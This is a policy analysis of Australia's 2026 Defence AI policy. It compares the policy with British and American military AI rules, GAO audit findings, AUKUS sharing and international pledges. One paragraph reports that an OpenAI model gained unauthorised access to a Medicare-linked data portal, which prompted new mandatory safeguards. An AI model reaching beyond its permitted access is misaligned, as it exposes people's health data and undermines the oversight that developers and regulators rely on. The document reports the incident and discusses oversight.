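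Turillazzi concludes that Defence has funded AI across almost its whole budget without governance to match. None of the budget lines in the article is for governance, but that proves little, since an investment program funds equipment and compliance staff would normally be paid from the department's running costs. The Centre's size is better evidence, because even if its staff had tripled since mid-2025, fewer than 40 people would be coordinating AI across a department with a budget of about A$63 billion a year.

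The Conversation's criticism still holds for doctrine. The review described in The Cove's article on targeting was still under way after the April strategy and, as the article notes, may not finish before the next deployment.

Defence's other publications since March, including its July capability reform and industry annex, deal with AI governance only indirectly. The Australian Army Journal's special issue is research, which soldiers are not required to follow. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, introduces the issue with a long list of unanswered questions.

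Officials have discussed the policy's aims in interviews, including the August podcast with Robards. These interviews are useful but not binding. Defence has been less forthcoming about some of its AI work with allies. In October 2026, iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia* reported its silence on a programme of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The line below the headline concerned the timetable for New Zealand's part, so at least one partner had been more open.

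Nine months is a short time to rewrite military doctrine, and it would be unfair to call the policy a failure because the review is unfinished. Reporting, however, needs little preparation. Defence could publish a page each year giving the number of systems on its register, how many it rates as high risk, how many incident reviews it has held and how many staff check compliance. None of those totals would help an enemy defeat a particular system. ASD, which has more secrets to protect than most of Defence, has committed to an annual submission on AI to the parliamentary intelligence committee.

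### The mandatory safeguards of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, those that build the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce the standards. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. Companies that fail to comply will face significant penalties.

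The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health scheme. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, which roughly means a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

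These safeguards do not determine how Defence must behave, because the duties fall on developers, as White also makes clear in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Defence mainly uses frontier models rather than developing them, so it does not need an exemption to stay outside the duties as announced. A company that sells Defence a model would have to comply, and Defence would benefit from the independent evaluation without paying for it.

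Any exemption for military work will depend on legislation. The government had announced a wider set of national standards in July, in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department was to draft them, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a bill was likely in early 2027. Parliament also set up its own inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee had delivered a final report with more than 40 recommendations by 24 November, Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported.

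The drafters will have to deal with Defence in at least two situations. In the first, Defence retrains a company's model on Defence data. The law would need to say which of them is the developer, because the company built most of the model but Defence may have changed how it behaves. In the second, a company installs its model on a classified network and the model misbehaves there. An incident report could reveal what Defence was using the model for, and an independent evaluator might lack the security clearance to investigate.

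A blanket exemption for defence would remove an outside check from the models whose failures could do the most harm, though it would be the simplest answer and has precedents. Australia's civilian AI policy excludes the defence portfolio, and the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Parliament could instead keep the duties but change who receives the information. Evaluators with clearance could examine classified uses, and companies could report incidents in those uses to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or a cleared branch of the new regulator. The law should also require the regulator to warn Defence when problems appear elsewhere with a model Defence uses, so that an Accountable Officer who has accepted the model's known risks learns about new ones.

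## How the policy compares with allied policies and international pledges

Britain and the United States began writing rules for military AI before Australia and have written more of them. Australian forces share equipment, intelligence and software with both countries, so differences between the three countries' rules will affect joint operations.

### The British and American documents

Britain's main document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It has 209 numbered paragraphs and distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. Its five ethical principles, which date from 2022, closely resemble Australia's. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

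The United States has no single equivalent policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and in 2022 it issued a plan for carrying them out. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, separately governs weapons with autonomous functions. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

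American policy changed direction in 2026. On 9 January the Pentagon issued three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set an "AI-first" agenda to be pursued at wartime speed. One was an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Earlier "Responsible AI" principles restrained what the military built and used. The strategy keeps the term but extends it to include using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications.

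Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a technology vendor's summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy, lists two deadlines. AI contracts must include "any lawful use" language within 180 days (by 8 July 2026), and the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Read literally, that power covers much of the Pentagon's own guidance on responsible AI, because little of it is in statute.

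On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order's aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 text used in the table may no longer describe American practice.

| Matter | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
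| Who is accountable | An Accountable Officer for each system at its current stage | A senior officer for responsible AI in each organisation; identified people for each part of a system's life | Those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon; a chief digital and AI officer oversees policy |
| Human role | Human judgement is "central"; the Accountable Officer ensures a suitable control model | "Meaningful human control", through involvement that suits the context | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force |
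| Legal review | Treaty duty for new weapons; early advice on AI in weapons | Treaty duty for new weapons; legal advice at the start of every AI project | National policy for weapons |
| Risk levels | None | Five, which determine who must approve | Extra senior approval for certain autonomous weapons |
| Testing | "Robust", with no method | Separate verification data; tests at and beyond the edge of intended conditions; retesting after updates | Realistic tests of weapons; a separate manual for operational tests of AI |
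| Named officials | Examples of posts | List of organisations with a senior officer | Posts that approve autonomous weapons |
| Reporting | No regular report | Yearly internal statements; a public summary in 2025 | Notice to Congress of waivers; published outside audits |

### What the differences amount to

The British directive has a risk scale, which Australia's policy lacks. Each use of AI gets one of five ratings, from minor to critical, based on the likelihood and impact of harm. The service or agency concerned can approve a minor or moderate risk. A major risk goes to a defence-wide committee, and a critical risk goes to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to a minister.

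A weakness of the scale is that it rates the risk that would remain if every control worked as intended. For example, the hypothetical vehicle-recognition tool might be a critical risk without an analyst to check its output. A project team could rate it as moderate, and so send the decision to a more junior approver, by assuming that the analyst will catch nearly every error. That is a poor assumption if the analyst tends to trust the tool. Australia's civilian agencies record the risk both before and after mitigation, which makes such optimistic assumptions easier to notice.

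Britain's policy is also clearer about when staff must stop an AI system. They must safely halt development or deployment if the system is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The American principle that AI should be "governable" similarly calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Australia's policy requires "provisions for the risk of failure", which could include an off switch, but it does not oblige anyone to use one.

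The British ministry accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual machine-learning decision in terms a person would understand. It relies instead on testing, which can establish the overall risk even when nobody can explain a particular output. This approach is close to the more sensible reading of Australia's requirement that inputs and outputs be "traceable", and Australia could have avoided the argument over cognitive jammers by adopting similar wording.

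British teams must identify everyone an AI system affects, explicitly including the targets of military action, and assess whether the benefits justify the harm. Australia's human-centric principle only requires Defence to consider the impact. When a system is updated, British testers must check its old behaviour as well as its new behaviour, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. This would reveal, for example, that a vehicle recognition tool had learned to recognise lorries in forest but become worse at recognising them in open country.

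Australia's policy is stricter than Britain's in some respects. Its Accountable Officer answers for a particular system, while a British senior officer answers for how a whole organisation governs AI and does not certify individual systems. Australia's policy also covers all AI for Defence's use, whereas Britain's JSP 936 excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk. The exclusion reduces paperwork, but someone must still notice when staff begin using these tools for riskier work, such as summarising intelligence on targets.

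The American rules are most demanding for autonomous weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), three senior officials must approve a weapon subject to the extra review before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the head of research and engineering at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second. Australia's policy does not require anyone so senior to approve a weapon, although expensive ones may go to ministers under Australia's procurement rules.

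The deputy secretary of defense can waive the American review for "urgent military need". A law summarised by the legislation database AGORA requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. Congress may go further, since a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

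The extra review does not cover software that only recommends targets, because Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems. The British directive expressly covers decision-support tools. It advises teams to identify other sources of information operators could consult, and it requires any product made with AI to be labelled as such. A British commander should therefore at least know that a target list was produced partly by AI.

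### Whether detailed plans deliver

Critics of Australia's policy have said it gives little detail on implementation. Allies have more detailed plans, and the best evidence of what those plans have achieved is *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan was much more specific than anything Australia has published. It divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an organisation. Twenty-nine of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the audit.

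The plan depended on cooperation between the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon. A Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to provide this, but it did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with problems they encountered during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out what others did when it was trying to set up its own governance. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter to define its members' roles or how often they must meet, so it could easily lapse again.

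The Pentagon had also authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The division's parent office has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The office also lost rank in August 2025, when its head stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense and moved under the official in charge of research and engineering.

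The GAO reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). If three people had reviewed all 378, each would have had 126 uses to review and about two working days a year for each. In practice the armed services and agencies do most of the reviewing, and Australia's hub-and-spoke model is meant to divide the work in the same way.

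The auditors therefore asked ten of those organisations about one use of AI each. The results were uneven:

- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.
- Six had identified operational risks for the chosen use, and four had not.
- Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would.
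- Four reported that none of the requirements for their chosen use matched the Pentagon's own tenets of responsible AI.

Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the survey took place between June and August 2025, before the January strategy. But the failures were basic, and more principles will not help an organisation that does not know whether anyone will monitor a system. Some of the reasons were practical. The Marine Corps could not use the responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force found that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

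In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department was overdue in writing an implementation plan for its 2023 AI strategy, which left the AI office's responsibilities unclear. An earlier GAO review of the workforce had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI staff. The department partly agreed, then reported that it needed more money. That recommendation and others on collaboration were still open as of May 2026, so the GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

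The Pentagon set up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needs revising, which the GAO accepted as meeting a 2022 recommendation. It also agreed with both October 2026 recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but set no date for completing them.

The British evidence is more encouraging, but it is weaker because it comes from the Ministry of Defence itself. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations, including the army, had nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, and that more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry nevertheless said its implementation was at "a formative stage", and it was still turning its general policy into guidance for particular uses. In their statements, all the senior officers identified the shortage of qualified staff as the most significant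 challenge, and some technical experts were supporting the work on top of their normal jobs.

That account contains almost no numbers. It omits how many AI systems are in use, how many received each risk rating, and whether anyone halted a project. The ministry describes its level of governance as well matched to its level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams.

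Independent research has also found the directive hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a paper that identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to the paper, the directive was a foundation that still needed better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The ministry had anticipated some of these difficulties, describing the directive in its cover note as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools to support it did not yet exist.

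The United States is the only one of the three whose governance of military AI an outside auditor has examined closely and reported on in public, so it would be unfair to conclude that it governs military AI worst. A detailed plan does not ensure that the work gets done, but it allows an auditor to measure what was left undone. The GAO could count 29 unfinished tasks because the Pentagon had listed 64. An auditor in Canberra would have no such list to start from. Australia's Defence AI Centre, which had a dozen staff in mid-2025, also faces a similar shortage of people.

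### Who sets the limits on a military's AI

All three policies assume that governments decide how their armed forces use AI, subject to the law. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over whether a supplier can set limits too. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in law. After the two sides split in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

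In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, as Bot Mutiny also reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

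The Pentagon has a reasonable point about democratic control, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. A commander also should not discover during a battle that a supplier disapproves of the mission. But "any lawful use" is a sound standard only if the law is adequate, and no treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, so its refusal to let the model select targets can be a warning about the product as well as a moral position. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the definitions in Directive 3000.09 became part of this argument, and it favours updating them.

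Australia's policy has no clause on suppliers' terms of use. Defence could accept a contract that bans a certain use, and the Accountable Officer would then have to record the ban as a limitation. But Defence should not treat such a ban as one of its own safeguards, because the supplier could drop it at the next renewal.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That concern applies to any supplier that can change a model after selling it, and it is greater for Australia because the leading suppliers are foreign. An American company might change a model for commercial reasons or because the US government told it to. Defence can reduce the danger by running a fixed copy on its own computers, though it would miss improvements and security fixes until it had tested each new version.

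### Sharing AI under AUKUS Pillar II

AUKUS is best known for Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under its second part, Pillar II, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly develop and share other military technology, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and electronic warfare. In an early trial in England in April 2023, the three countries operated a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight.

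The trial shows why three separate sets of rules can be awkward. Suppose Australia supplies the vehicle-recognition model, American engineers retrain it during a mission, and a British drone then uses it to find targets. Under Australia's policy, an Accountable Officer should have documented and accepted the original model's risks. The British directive requires a senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, which includes obtaining a statement of AI ethics assurance. That statement would have to describe the retrained model, which may be only minutes old. Australia's policy has no rule on accepting a model from an ally or giving one away, beyond the general duties that apply to any AI Defence uses.

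Australia could meet the British requirement with little extra work by adding to the Accountable Officer's record. The record would need to include the version of the system it covers, the conditions in which testers approved that version and any restrictions from the legal review. If the three countries agreed on a common format, an Australian officer could use an American or British record instead of starting again. This would also help the commander who has 90 seconds to act on an ally's recommendation, because much of the checking would already be done.

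The partners would still have to do their own legal work, because "any lawful use" in an American contract means lawful for the United States, which has not joined some of the treaties that bind Australia and Britain. The British directive also covers AI that Britain has developed and shares with an ally. The responsible officer should check as far as possible that the ally will use it in line with British policy. Australia has no matching clause, so an Australian research team could send a model to an American partner without asking what it will be used for, unless export controls or project terms required the team to ask.

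Differences in how quickly American and Australian forces adopt new models may cause more trouble than differences in law. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days. American units adopt each one 30 days after release, while Australian units need 90 days to test it. The two forces would never run the same version, because the Americans would move to the next model on the day the Australians received the previous one. An American warning about a fault might not apply to the Australian version, and one headquarters' software might flag a target that the other's does not.

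Australia could close the gap by accepting American test results, but it would then depend on American testing while the Pentagon is trying to shorten it. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision of Directive 3000.09 could create risks for allies as well as American troops, and asked how the Pentagon would mitigate the effects of faster fielding or compressed testing. For low-risk software, Australia can reasonably rely on American results and check a sample. For targeting tools, staying a version behind would be safer.

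One partner's dispute with a supplier could also affect the rest of the alliance. If a shared planning tool used Claude, American participants might have to remove it while British and Australian ones could keep it. The partners can limit this problem by designing shared systems that let them replace the model, and by testing a second model in advance.

### The pledges that the policy implements

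The Department of Defence says the policy implements Australia's commitments under three international documents. None is legally binding. Two came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that the United States and China endorsed. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that the United States endorsed but China did not. The third document is the Political Declaration, an American initiative of 2023 that the United Kingdom also supports.

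The Declaration is the easiest to compare with the policy because it lists specific measures. The REAIM documents are broader and consist partly of calls for further discussion. The table compares the main commitments with the policy's text only, so it does not show whether Defence carries out some of them through other rules.

| Commitment | Document | Clause in the Australian policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
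| Take steps such as legal reviews to keep AI lawful | Declaration | Lawfulness; AI in weapon systems | Covered |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Declaration | Accountable Officers | Partly: no minimum rank |
| Minimise unintended bias | Declaration | Bias and harm mitigation | Covered |
| Make methods, data sources and documentation auditable | Declaration | Explainable; control measures | Partly: no rule on data sources |
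| Train users to understand limits and resist automation bias | Declaration | Control models | Partly: automation bias absent |
| Give AI explicit, well-defined uses | Declaration | Reliable and secure | Covered |
| Test throughout the life cycle and monitor systems that learn | Declaration | Control measures | Partly: no rule for systems that learn |
| Be able to disengage or deactivate a faulty system | Declaration | Reliable and secure | Partly: no express duty |
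| Publish appropriate information on implementation | Declaration | None | Missing, apart from the policy itself |
| Develop a national framework for military AI | Call to Action | The whole policy | Covered |
| Govern data quality and protection from early design | Call to Action | None; a data strategy is listed as related | Missing |
| Keep appropriate human involvement in the use of force | Blueprint | Accountable Officers; control models | Partly: no minimum level |
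| Keep human control over nuclear weapons decisions | Blueprint | None | Missing |
| Stop AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction | Blueprint | None | Missing |

The policy covers the broad subjects well, and several of its phrases, including "well-defined" uses, closely follow the Declaration. Most of the partial entries arise because Defence adopted the general aim but left out the detail staff would need to carry it out. For example, the Declaration links training to automation bias, while the policy requires only that training match the risk. A course that taught analysts only how to operate a system might satisfy the policy but do nothing to stop them from approving every target.

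The most surprising omission is a rule on data, because many AI faults, such as the vehicle tool's trouble in forest, begin with the training data. A British team would have to record where its data came from and keep the verification data separate from the training data. Defence has a separate data strategy, but the AI policy only lists it among related documents and does not require Accountable Officers to apply it.

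Australia has no nuclear weapons, which may explain why the policy does not mention them. But the Blueprint's commitment covers actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The joint Australian-American facility at Pine Gap, in central Australia, helps provide early warning of missile launches. If AI processed such a warning, an error in Australia could influence a decision in Washington. Adding a sentence to the policy that kept a person responsible for passing on these warnings would place little burden on Defence. The commitment on the spread of weapons of mass destruction is less pressing here, because Australia also addresses it through treaties and export controls.

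The lack of a provision for public reporting weakens the other commitments because other governments cannot tell whether Australia is keeping them. Defence has released the policy, which counts as some information on implementation. Britain's 2025 progress report is more informative, even without figures, because it discloses problems that other countries can learn from.

### The February 2026 summit

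The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a month before Defence published its policy. Australia and the United Kingdom endorsed the closing document, but the United States and China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, compared with about 60 for the Blueprint.

The new document affirms that people are responsible for weapons that use AI. It also encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and, where security allows, exchanging information about national oversight. Defence's policy already covers most of these subjects, but it does not cite the document, probably because Defence had largely finished drafting by then. Exchanging information would require the most new work, because Defence would have to decide what it can tell other governments about its own oversight.

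The American refusal matters more to Australia than the Chinese one, because Australia shares military AI with the United States. The document is voluntary, so Australia can still work with a partner that rejects it. But the United States has not made the same promise, so Australia will have to rely on a contract or an AUKUS agreement to get test results or a risk assessment from an American supplier.
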